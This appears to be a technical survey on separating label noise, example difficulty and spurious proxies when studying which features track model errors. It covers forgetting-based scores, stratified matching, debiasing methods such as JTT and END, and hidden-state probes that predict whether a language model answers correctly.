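Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. Suppose a training set of n photographs contains a single overhead view of a cow. If the other photographs give no clue to its label, the network can label it correctly only by memorizing it. Memorizing it is useful if overhead views make up roughly 1 in n of all photographs, because more will turn up later. It is almost useless if the photograph is an outlier unlikely to recur. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a network has to memorize both kinds of photograph to achieve the lowest error rate.

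Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% will be the only example from their subpopulation. With ten classes, an algorithm that fails to fit these examples will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

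Feldman defines how strongly a network memorizes an example as

P(correct label when trained with the example) − P(correct label when trained without it)

where "correct" means matching the dataset's label. If networks get the overhead cow right 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.75. A suitcase labeled "purse" could easily score 0.90, since the rest of the data suggests a different label. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, likewise notes that an example's influence on its own prediction does not separate mislabeled examples from useful rare ones. George and colleagues describe the same difficulty wherever there are few similar examples to compare.

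### Second-split forgetting

More training can help to tell these examples apart. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, use this procedure:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it gets every label there right.
3. Continue training on the second half only, and test the network on the first half after each epoch.
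4. For each example in the first half, record the epoch after which the network never again gives its label. This is the second-split forgetting time.

The network quickly forgets that a suitcase was labeled "purse", because the second half contains many correctly labeled suitcases. It forgets a rare overhead view more slowly, because few photographs in the second half resemble it enough to change the network's prediction. Maini and colleagues also consider complex examples, which belong to groups that are harder to learn but not rare. The network tends not to forget these, because the second half contains more examples of the same kind with the same labels.

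To test the method, they assigned random wrong labels to 10% of the images in several datasets. The table shows the AUROC for picking out these images. Learning time is the epoch after which the network always gets an example right during training on the first half. Summed confidence is essentially cartography's confidence.

| Dataset | Forgetting time | Learning time | Epochs answered correctly | Summed confidence | Forgetting and learning time combined |
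|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.926 |
| Imagenette | 0.931 | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.957 |

The paper claims that forgetting time outperforms the existing scores on every dataset, but its results contradict this for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The combined score does better than any individual score in the table.

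Two further experiments show why combining learning time with forgetting time helps. Maini and colleagues built a dataset in which each class had five subgroups of 32 to 500 images. Learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, while forgetting time hardly did. They also mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with simpler images of handwritten digits. Learning time separated the photographs from the digits but not the correctly labeled photographs from the mislabeled ones, while forgetting time did the opposite. An example that the network learns late and forgets early is therefore probably mislabeled, and one learned late but retained is more likely to be rare or complex. The evidence for separating rare from complex examples is weaker and comes mainly from synthetic data and a theoretical analysis of linear models.

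This classification can fail when a network relies on a proxy. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, the examples it forgot earliest included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. These images were correctly labeled, but their backgrounds were more typical of the other class.

The method also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. If the rate is very low in the second stage, the network may forget nothing. Forgetting time is defined only for training examples, so a study of errors on test images needs another score, such as the error rate of other networks.

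### Matching step by step

With a difficulty score in hand, researchers can check whether a feature still tracks errors among images of similar difficulty.

1. Score every image, preferably without using the answers of the network under study.
2. Group images with similar scores into strata, or pair each image on which the feature is active with a similar one on which it is inactive.
3. Check the balance, meaning that the scores within each stratum or across the pairs are about the same whether the feature is active or not.
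4. Compare the error rates for active and inactive images within each stratum.
5. Average the gaps, weighting each stratum by its share of the images on which the feature is active.

Suppose the feature is active on 1,000 of 2,000 images, and the score is the error rate of other networks.

| Error rate of other networks | Errors, feature active | Errors, feature inactive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
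| Below 10% | 12 of 200 (6%) | 24 of 600 (4%) | 2 points |
| 10% to 40% | 75 of 300 (25%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 5 points |
| Above 40% | 280 of 500 (56%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 6 points |
| All images | 367 of 1,000 (36.7%) | 134 of 1,000 (13.4%) | 23.3 points |

The matched gap is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.9 points, so most of the original gap came from the mix of easy and hard images. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 11 points, largely because half of the weight falls on a stratum in which the feature is inactive on only 100 images. Weighting by the images on which the feature is inactive would give 3.3 points instead, but that is the gap for a different, mostly easy set of images.

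Even the 4.9 points may be due to difficulty. Suppose the balance check shows that, in the hardest stratum, other networks are wrong on 56% of active images and 50% of inactive ones. That difference in difficulty would be enough to produce the whole 6-point gap there. Narrower strata or pairing would reduce this problem. But the hardest stratum has 500 active images and only 100 inactive ones, so pairing would leave at least 400 active images without a partner unless the researchers used some inactive images more than once. For language models, comparing several answers to the same question removes the need to estimate the question's difficulty.

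In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, a preprint on a small language model, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) found a difference that matching reduced but did not remove. They compared gradients, which indicate how training on a problem would change the model. Gradients for easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as those for a group of very hard problems. But the model had solved the hard problems less often, so each of their gradients averaged fewer correct answers and was noisier. When the researchers used equal numbers of correct answers, the ratio fell to 1.54.

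Regression adjustment is an alternative to matching. Researchers fit an equation such as

log(odds of error) = a + b × activity + c × difficulty

and read b as the association between activity and errors at a fixed level of difficulty. This uses the full range of activity rather than dividing it into active and inactive, and it can include rarity or other confounds as further terms. But it assumes that difficulty affects the log odds in a straight line. If errors rise more steeply among the hardest images, and the feature is most active there, b will absorb some of the excess. Regression can also hide a lack of comparable images. If the feature is active on every hard image, stratifying leaves an empty cell in the table, while regression still produces an estimate by extrapolating from easier images.

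### What a noisy score leaves uncontrolled

Neither method removes all the confounding if the score is noisy. In the hedge example, where 80% of active images and 20% of inactive ones were hard, accurate strata reduced a 21-point gap to zero.

Now suppose the score puts 20% of the images in the wrong stratum, at random. Among images scored as hard, 94% of those where the feature is active really are hard, compared with 50% of those where it is inactive. If the model makes errors on 40% of hard images and 5% of easy ones, its error rate in this stratum is 37.9% when the feature is active and 22.5% when it is inactive, a gap of 15.4 points. The gap is the same among images scored as easy. Matching on this score therefore removes only about a quarter of the confounding.

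Real difficulty scores can be very noisy. Kwok and colleagues averaged scores over five training runs and used the average to split a dataset into an easier and a harder half. Two such averages placed 5–20% of the images in different halves. For language models, a common score is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Chakma and colleagues used this score to identify problems that their model solved at most 10% of the time. When they did this twice with 8 to 16 answers per problem, the two sets of problems had an overlap of only 0.63 to 0.73 (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either). They projected that they would need 242 answers per problem to reach an overlap of 0.90.

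These disagreements matter less than the 20% in the hedge example because they mostly involve problems near the threshold, which are similar in difficulty. But when difficulty is estimated from only a few training runs or sampled answers, a gap that remains after matching may be due entirely to measurement error.

### Overcontrol

A perfectly reliable score can still mislead if it depends on the proxy. Suppose a network recognises cows partly by pasture. Without pasture it is unsure, and it makes more mistakes when it is unsure, so its uncertainty is a step in the path from the missing pasture to the error. Comparing only images on which the network is equally unsure blocks that path and hides the effect of pasture. Adjusting for something that proxy reliance itself causes is called overcontrol.

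Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, show how strongly a proxy can affect a network's own difficulty score. They added a white patch to images of handwritten Japanese characters, in a different place for each class. A network trained on the patched images had a mean prediction depth of 1.06, compared with 5.25 for one trained on the originals. The first network had learned to rely on the patch and classified only about 8% of the original images correctly.

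They found a similar pattern in a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where chest drains are a known proxy for the condition. Mean prediction depth was 53 for a set of X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, and 75 for a set in which none did. Both sets included the same healthy people. The AUROC for telling patients from healthy people was 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without. Patients with drains may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the patch experiment. But if the network relies on drains, matching on prediction depth would remove part of the effect of that reliance.

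The following example assumes two sets of 1,000 cow photographs that are identical except for the background.

| Background | Network confident | Network unsure | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 18 errors in 900 (2%) | 40 errors in 100 (40%) | 58 (5.8%) |
| No pasture | 6 errors in 300 (2%) | 280 errors in 700 (40%) | 286 (28.6%) |

The missing pasture causes the whole gap of 22.8 points. Matching on the network's confidence reduces the gap to zero, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the background only marks difficulty. The counts for the hedge feature have the same pattern, and that feature really did only mark difficulty. The counts alone don't show whether the difficulty was there beforehand or came from relying on the proxy, so researchers have to know how the score was produced.

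A score based on the probability of the correct label is even worse. In a two-class task, the network is wrong whenever that probability is below 50%. Matching closely on its final value therefore compares errors only with other errors and correct answers only with other correct answers, so no feature can show a gap. Cartography's average over epochs has the same problem, but it is milder.

Using other networks does not solve the problem if they trained on the same photographs, because they may have learned the same proxy. Suppose their difficulty rating agrees with this network's confidence on 90% of images and is otherwise unrelated to its errors. Matching on the rating, and weighting each stratum by its share of the cows without pasture, reduces the gap from 22.8 points to 13.9. At 95% agreement, the gap falls to 9.0 points. Averaging over more networks makes a score less noisy, but when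 the networks share the proxy, matching on that score can also remove more of the real effect. Scores based on learning speed are affected too. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks learn the intended features more slowly when a proxy is simpler or more strongly correlated with the label.

Overcontrol is less of a problem when the proxy points to the wrong answer. A network may be confident that a camel on pasture is a cow, just as Baldock and colleagues' networks settled early on "airplane" for birds in the sky. Matching on the network's confidence in its answer would compare these images with others on which it was confident and usually right, so the difference in error rate would remain.

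Human difficulty scores don't depend on the proxies the network uses. If people find the two sets of cows equally easy, matching on people's accuracy or response time leaves the full gap of 22.8 points. But these scores don't capture what is hard only for machines, such as the clear cases that all six image models tested by Parrish and colleagues got wrong. People have little trouble recognizing a cow seen from above, so a feature for overhead views will still be associated with errors after matching, even if the network never uses it.

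A gap that disappears after matching on other networks' errors may still come from a proxy that the networks share. If the gap remains after matching on human scores, it may come from photographs that are difficult only for networks. Researchers who suspect a particular proxy can train the scoring networks on photographs in which it carries no information, for example with equal numbers of cows and camels on each background. Relying on pasture would not help these networks during training, but they will still make errors on hidden animals and rare viewpoints. This method requires enough photographs of the unusual combinations, and it does not address proxies that nobody has thought of.

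## When label noise and proxy reliance occur together

Even when most of a model's recorded errors are labeling mistakes, the model may still rely on a proxy. Take the network that tells cows from camels by background alone, and suppose that 10% of the labels on its 2,000 photographs are wrong, at random. On average, the counts are:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background typical of the animal | 1,737 recorded successes | 193 recorded errors |
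| Background typical of the other animal | 63 recorded errors | 7 recorded successes |

Three quarters of the 256 recorded errors are correct answers with wrong labels, yet the network uses nothing but the background.

### Treating errors as evidence of a proxy

Some training methods assume that a network's errors are the cases where its proxy fails. One is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced in 2021:

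1. Train a first network in the ordinary way.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Add extra copies of these images to the training set and train a second network.

This works well for the cows and camels if every label is right. The first network's errors on pasture are the 50 camels there. If each error counts 20 times, these camels carry as much weight as 1,000 images, about the same as the 980 cows on pasture. Pasture is then almost useless for predicting the animal, so the second network has to learn what the animals look like.

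With 10% label noise, the errors on pasture are 45 correctly labeled camels and 98 cows labeled "camel". Counting each error 20 times gives them the weight of 2,860 images, compared with 887 pasture images labeled "cow". A second network that still relied on the background would learn to answer "camel" on pasture, which is wrong for 95% of the images there.

Oh and colleagues observed a similar reversal on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. JTT's average accuracy was 86.5% with clean training labels, 67.0% with 10% noise and 13.5% with 20% noise, compared with 50% for guessing at random between the two classes.

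Much less noise can do harm when exceptions to the proxy are rare. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports results on sorting handwritten digits into five classes, where 99.5% of the images in each class had that class's background color. With 0.1% of labels wrong, JTT's worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of class and background that the network handles worst) fell from 76.4% to 64.4%, although the clean result varied by about 6 points between runs. If JTT's first network relied only on color, about a sixth of its recorded errors would be labeling mistakes.

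Joshi and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy fell for two methods that use each image's background. Group balancing, which draws equally from every combination of class and background, fell from 76.8% to 64.2%. GroupDRO, which gives the most weight to the combination with the highest loss, fell from 74.8% to 56.9%. Both methods use the label to assign each image to a group, so they would count a cow on pasture mislabeled as a camel as one of the rare camels on pasture.

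### Selecting images by uncertainty

Oh and colleagues' alternative, entropy-based debiasing (END), changes the second step of JTT by collecting the images on which the first network is most uncertain, rather than those it misclassifies. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the network's class probabilities, using the same formula as for annotators' votes.

Entropy has an advantage over loss because it does not depend on the image's own label. If wrong labels fall at random on 10% of images and the network has not memorized them, about 10% of the most uncertain images will be mislabeled, as in any other set chosen without reference to the labels. A wrong label usually raises the loss, so high-loss images are mislabeled more often than average. Oh and colleagues prove this for a simple mathematical model of the data.

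They also prove that, in the same model, the uncertain images tend to be the exceptions they want. Each image consists of d features that are either on or off. Feature i is on with probability pᵢ in one class and pᵢ′ in the other, independently of the other features once the class is known. The two classes are equally common, and noise flips each label with probability η, which is below one half. A linear model fitted to unlimited data by least squares then gives feature i the weight

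βᵢ = (1 − 2η) · k · (pᵢ − pᵢ′) / vᵢ

where vᵢ is the feature's average variance within a class and k is the same for all features. Neither depends on η. Noise therefore shrinks all the weights by the same factor, which makes the model less confident but leaves the order of images from most to least uncertain unchanged. The theorem states that, when d is large enough, almost all of the most uncertain images have unusually few of the features typical of their true class.

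The theorem covers every feature that differs between the classes, including intended ones, so such an image need not be an exception to a proxy. A half-hidden cow on pasture could qualify as easily as a clear cow in the desert. High entropy therefore distinguishes proxy exceptions from random label noise, but not from difficult or ambiguous images.

The theorem also assumes many separate features, none close to perfectly reliable. A network that relies mostly on one cue can be confident on the images where that cue points to the wrong label. For example, the background-only network gives "cow" the same probability on every pasture image, so entropy could not separate the 50 camels there from the 980 cows.

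Real networks bring two more problems, since they memorize wrong labels and tend to be overconfident. END changes the training of the first network to limit both:

- The loss is 2 − 2q, where q is the probability given to the recorded label. It can never exceed 2, so a wrong label has limited influence.
- A penalty discourages very confident answers.
- The final probabilities are an average over several snapshots of the network, taken during training with added random noise.

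The second network then trains in the ordinary way, with extra copies of the uncertain images.

Oh and colleagues tested END on Waterbirds and CelebA after flipping training labels at random. CelebA is a set of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the proxy is gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | Clean labels | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
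|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

At 10% label noise, JTT did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds but still much better on CelebA. END's results hardly changed on either dataset, but another method, which uses some images with annotated backgrounds, beat it on both datasets when the labels were clean and on Waterbirds at 10% noise.

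The flipped labels suit END because they are unrelated to the images. If annotators make more mistakes on hazy photographs, and the network is also less certain about those photographs, wrong labels will be more common among the images it is uncertain about. Oh and colleagues also tested END on data with natural noise, where the task was to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On one of these datasets, the worst-group error was 0.785 with END and 0.860 with ordinary training, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Training with added copies of the highest-loss examples raised the error to 1.196.

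END also selects images much less precisely than its accuracy might suggest. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, birds on the "wrong" background made up at most 30% of the images it selected, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. That was enough to improve training, but most of the selected images were not exceptions to the proxy. So a network's uncertainty about a particular image is weak evidence that a proxy misled it.

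### Repairing the annotations or the labels

Mistakes in the background annotations cause similar problems. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) analyses methods that use such annotations to give rare groups more weight. Suppose two rare combinations of class and background each make up 2% of a dataset, two common ones each make up 48%, and 5% of the background annotations are wrong. Each rare group will then appear to contain 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 48% = 4.3% of the data, and more than half of those examples will actually belong to a common group.

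Their solution, regularized annotation of domains (RAD), doesn't need background annotations. It fits a new last layer with a strong penalty on the weights, so the layer uses only a few features, which the researchers expect to be proxies. RAD then gives the images this layer misclassifies more weight in a second round of training. Like JTT, it treats these images as exceptions to the proxies, so it can also give more weight to images whose class labels are wrong.

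Label noise and proxy reliance can together severely reduce a model's accuracy, according to *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024). With 20% of class labels wrong, RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 91.2% to 50.7% on Waterbirds and from 83.9% to zero on CelebA.

The proposed remedy, label spreading, cleans the labels before RAD uses them. It replaces each image's label with the most common label among the images with the most similar internal representations. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and all the neighbors belong to the same class, a vote of five neighbors is wrong 6% of the time and a vote of fifteen 0.4%. With label spreading, RAD reached 89.9% on Waterbirds and 82.3% on CelebA at the same noise level.

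Both results are higher than END's, but the comparison is uneven. The representations came from a network trained on clean labels, while END trained on noisy labels from the start. On Waterbirds, the last layer was also trained on images in which the background no longer predicted the type of bird.

Label spreading can also hide reliance on a proxy, as confident learning can. If a network represents mainly the background, most of the neighbors of a camel on pasture will be cows, and their vote will change its label to "cow". Stromberg and colleagues saw signs of this problem with colored digits, which formed several clusters per class. Using too many neighbors made the labels less accurate, probably because some small clusters lay closer to the other class than to their own.

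### When a proxy and an incomplete label have the same cause

Label noise in real photographs is often not random. When two objects tend to appear together, a model can learn to use one as a proxy for the other, and some images will show both objects but carry only one label.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found many such cases by sorting images according to how strongly proxies appear in them. They used the spurious features that crowd workers had identified for 357 ImageNet classes. An image's spuriosity is the average, over its class's spurious features, of

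(activity on the image − mean activity in the class) / standard deviation in the class

The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity in a class, minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Otters, for example, usually appear with water, so a model that relies on water should do worse on otters on land and have a positive gap.

All 89 models Wang and colleagues tested had positive average gaps across the classes, ranging from 10 to 30 points. The models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues infer that reliance on proxies depends more on the training data than on the training method. But otters on land may be harder to recognize for reasons other than proxy reliance, and difficulty that affects all models would also produce this correlation.

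In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the proxy was prominent. For "car wheel", the proxy is the metal body of a car, and accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images where it was most prominent. This is probably because the car body is also an intended feature for ImageNet's several car classes. A model shown a whole car will often name the car instead of its wheel. Of the spurious features, 63.8% were intended features for some other class.

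Many of these recorded errors are probably not true errors. According to the ReaL labels, which can list several objects per image, 14% of all validation images contain more than one labeled object. In classes with a spurious gap below −20 points, 42% of high-spuriosity images do. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, the share is 80% among the tenth of images with the highest spuriosity and 8% among the tenth with the lowest, though each of these two figures comes from only about 25 images.

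The car-body feature therefore tracks recorded errors for two reasons. It helps determine the answer, at least in the network that supplied the features, where Wang and colleagues selected it for its contribution to the "car wheel" score. The label is also incomplete because it omits the car.

Suppose a model is tested on ten images labeled "car wheel" that show a prominent car and ten that show only a wheel. It answers "car wheel" on three of the first ten and names the car on the other seven, and it gets nine of the bare wheels right. The spurious gap is 30% − 90% = −60 points. If corrected labels accept either answer on the first ten images, the gap becomes 100% − 90% = +10 points. The feature's association with errors reverses, although the model's use of the car body hasn't changed.

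Wang and colleagues also compared two ways to reduce reliance on proxies. Retraining the last layer on the 100 lowest-spuriosity training images in each class cut the average gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining it on images the model had misclassified, as in JTT, did not close the gap and lowered accuracy more. Wrong and incomplete labels among the misclassified images are a plausible reason, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of images that were merely hard.

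### Can wrong labels increase reliance on a proxy?

Label noise may also affect what a network learns in ordinary training. A large enough network can fit every training label by learning a simple rule and memorizing the exceptions. With clean labels, a rule based on the animal's shape has no exceptions among the 2,000 photographs, while a rule based on the background has 70. With 10% noise, the shape rule has 200 exceptions and the background rule has 256, so a network that learns shape has only 56 fewer images to memorize. With 30% noise, the difference is 28.

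In general, if a proxy agrees with the true class on a share γ of n images and a share η of labels is wrong, the intended feature saves

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

memorized images. Qiao and Low build their theorem on this quantity. In the linear models they study, training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. A solution that uses only the proxy has smaller weights than one that uses only the intended feature if

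‖w_intended‖² − ‖w_proxy‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

The left side measures how much simpler the proxy is to use, and C measures how hard it is, on average, to memorize one image. Noise lowers the right side, so a smaller advantage in simplicity is enough for the model to rely on the proxy. More data raises the right side. The theorem assumes that the intended features separate the true classes perfectly and that there are enough irrelevant features to memorize every exception. It also compares only these two extreme solutions, whereas a trained model can use both kinds of feature.

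Simulations are consistent with the theorem. In one, a proxy matched the class in 99% of 1,000 examples. With clean labels, the model made almost no errors on exceptions, where the proxy did not match the class. As label noise increased, errors rose much more on these exceptions than on other examples. Training on more data reduced the errors even with noisy labels.

Real data provide much less support. Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the labels in versions of Waterbirds and CelebA that kept the proxy's correlation with the class. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training and for two methods, IRM and V-REx, that had resisted memorizing wrong labels in tests on colored digits.

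| Method | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.4% |
| V-REx | 78.3% | 66.6% | 73.9% | 69.9% |

If noise harmed ordinary training mainly by increasing its reliance on the proxy, V-REx and IRM should both have lost less performance than ordinary training. V-REx did, but IRM lost about as much as ordinary training on Waterbirds and twice as much on CelebA. Across all their datasets, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that resistance to noise improves results.

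Worst-group accuracy may also drop simply because noise has made the network less accurate overall. Greater reliance on a proxy should lower worst-group accuracy more than average accuracy, but Oh and colleagues' results for ordinary training do not show this. On CelebA, 30% noise lowered average accuracy from 95.2% to 85.8% but worst-group accuracy only from 48.7% to 48.5%. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell by 7.6 points and worst-group accuracy by 5.8.

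Qiao and Low suggest why the effect may be weak in practice. Networks that start from pretrained weights need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorize wrong labels. A proxy may also be no easier to learn than the intended feature. Gender, for instance, may be harder to recognize in a photograph than blond hair.

### What correcting the labels can establish

Correcting the test labels can strengthen or weaken the evidence for a proxy. Correction would replace the background-only network's 256 recorded errors with 70 true errors, all on animals with the other animal's usual background. It would remove most of the evidence in the car-wheel case, although the model still uses the car body.

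Correcting the training labels requires training a new network. If a feature tracked only the old network's errors, noise may have made that network rely on the feature, or the network may have learned the annotators' mistakes on images where the feature was active. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can test both networks on correctly labeled photographs in which the suspected proxy and the class vary independently, such as equal numbers of cows and camels on each background. If only the old network's answers follow the background, correcting the labels reduced reliance on the proxy. If both networks' answers follow it, the reliance did not depend on the noise.

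## Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question

An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time it processes the same photograph, so researchers have to estimate the photograph's difficulty from other evidence. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to probabilities it has computed, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Researchers can then compare its internal state on the two attempts, knowing that the question's difficulty, ambiguity and rarity are the same for both.

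Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question avoids relying on noisy difficulty scores. Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by regression, which works only as well as the difficulty estimate. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) samples 20 answers to each question and uses the share of correct answers as a variable in a regression. Even with 20 answers, that share has a standard error of 11 percentage points if the model's true accuracy on the question is 50%.

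### Scoring across and within questions

Most studies of correctness in language models use probes, which turn a hidden state (the model's internal activity at one token) into a single score. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a particularly simple probe. They average the hidden states that precede right answers, do the same for wrong ones, and subtract:

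w = μ_right − μ_wrong

The score of a new hidden state h is its position along this direction,

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A low score predicts an error.

Such a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions or by detecting that a particular attempt is going badly. The first is quite possible, since *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe can read a question's difficulty from hidden states. In the single-author preprint *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) separates the two contributions with the formula

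pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A score that depends only on the question gives both answers in such a pair the same value, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 9 times out of 10 and a hard one 2 times out of 10. A probe gives all answers to the easy question the same high score and all answers to the hard one the same low score. Of the 99 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, 25 are tied because both answers are to the same question, 72 have the right answer scored higher, and 2 have it scored lower. The pooled AUROC is (12.5 + 72)/99 = 0.85, although the probe's scores don't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

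λ, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that come from the same question, is zero if a study collects one answer per question. With four answers to each of 1,000 questions, and half of all the answers right, λ is at most 1 in 1,000.

Bulut closely reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a response. Its AUROC was 0.849 when responses to all problems were pooled, but 0.496, no better than chance, when right and wrong answers to the same problem were compared. On 192,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of each problem's difficulty that did not use the response being scored had an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also ran a test planned in advance on two small models. Adding measures of the first 512 tokens to a baseline of question features raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change was −0.05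 to +0.17, so the test found no clear signal but was too small to exclude a moderate one.

### Baselines that see only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 60,000 trivia questions, with one answer per question. Such a probe can only measure how hard a question is for the model.

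On the trivia questions, a classifier that used a separate model's numerical summary of the text did slightly better than the probe. The researchers then applied both to other kinds of question without retraining, and the probe's AUROC was 5 to 18 points above the best baseline for matching cities to countries and 10 to 22 points above it for people's birth years. They conclude that hidden states carry information about a model's own competence that the wording of the question lacks. This is plausible, but a feature that marks facts one model never learned still marks difficulty. No method predicted success well on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

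*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), another single-author preprint, addresses a narrower confound. Models often fail on facts from after their training cutoff, when their training data ends. Questions about such facts tend to name a recent year, so a probe that merely detected "2025" would predict errors. To separate errors from recent dates, Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, adds obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, correctly answered 62% of 143 questions about well-known older facts, 33% of 153 about obscure older facts, and 20% of 488 about newer facts.

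Kazei also compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to the hidden state. One used the words of the question, and another used simple properties such as the year it mentioned. A third added the subject area, and a fourth added both the subject area and the category of fact. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 points more accurate than the best of these classifiers across all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on older facts, and it was 2.5 points less accurate on obscure older facts. These differences are within the variation between test folds, and choosing the best of the model's layers gives the probe a slight advantage.

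The probe's margins over the best question-only classifier were much larger for Llama 3.2 3B on two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They were 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. The Llama margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed questions that the model had declined to answer. Hidden states can therefore contain much more information than these baselines extract from the question. But Kazei also collected only one answer per question, so the margin may again reflect which facts this model has learned.

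The labels add some uncertainty. An automated search of ConfabQA's 400 unverified reference answers flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and another 43 as ambiguous, but nobody has verified those flags either.

### Kirin's comparison on logic questions

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), also a single-author preprint, compared answers across different questions and within the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it puzzles made up of a few facts and rules, and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The model answered each puzzle four times, and a program that checks truth tables supplied the correct answers.

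In earlier versions of the study, the probe used the hidden states up to the final-answer line. An audit showed that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens and excluded responses that had already stated an answer. Kirin set these rules before generating the data.

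On the original questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 held-out answers, 45 of them wrong. The model's token confidence, the probability it gave to the tokens it picked, had an AUROC of 0.515. Prompt length and the number of proof steps together reached 0.686, which suggested that much of the probe's signal might come from question difficulty. Kirin therefore generated answers to 1,164 further questions with longer proofs and added six question features, including those two, to the baseline.

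The table gives AUROCs. The last column compares right and wrong answers to the same question, using 73 held-out pairs from 43 of the harder questions.

| Information used | Original questions, across | Harder questions, across | Harder questions, within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 | – |
| Token confidence and question features | – | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.74 |
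| All of the above | – | 0.734 | 0.69 |
| Visible text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.72 |

Across the harder questions, the hidden states did no better than token confidence and question features. Adding the hidden states to that baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This borderline result depended on how the software broke ties when dividing the questions into folds. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random tie orders.

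When both answers were to the same question, however, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of the pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%, which difficulty cannot explain. In checks Kirin ran after seeing the result, the figure was 71% for all 237 pairs from the harder questions and 68% for 209 pairs from the original ones.

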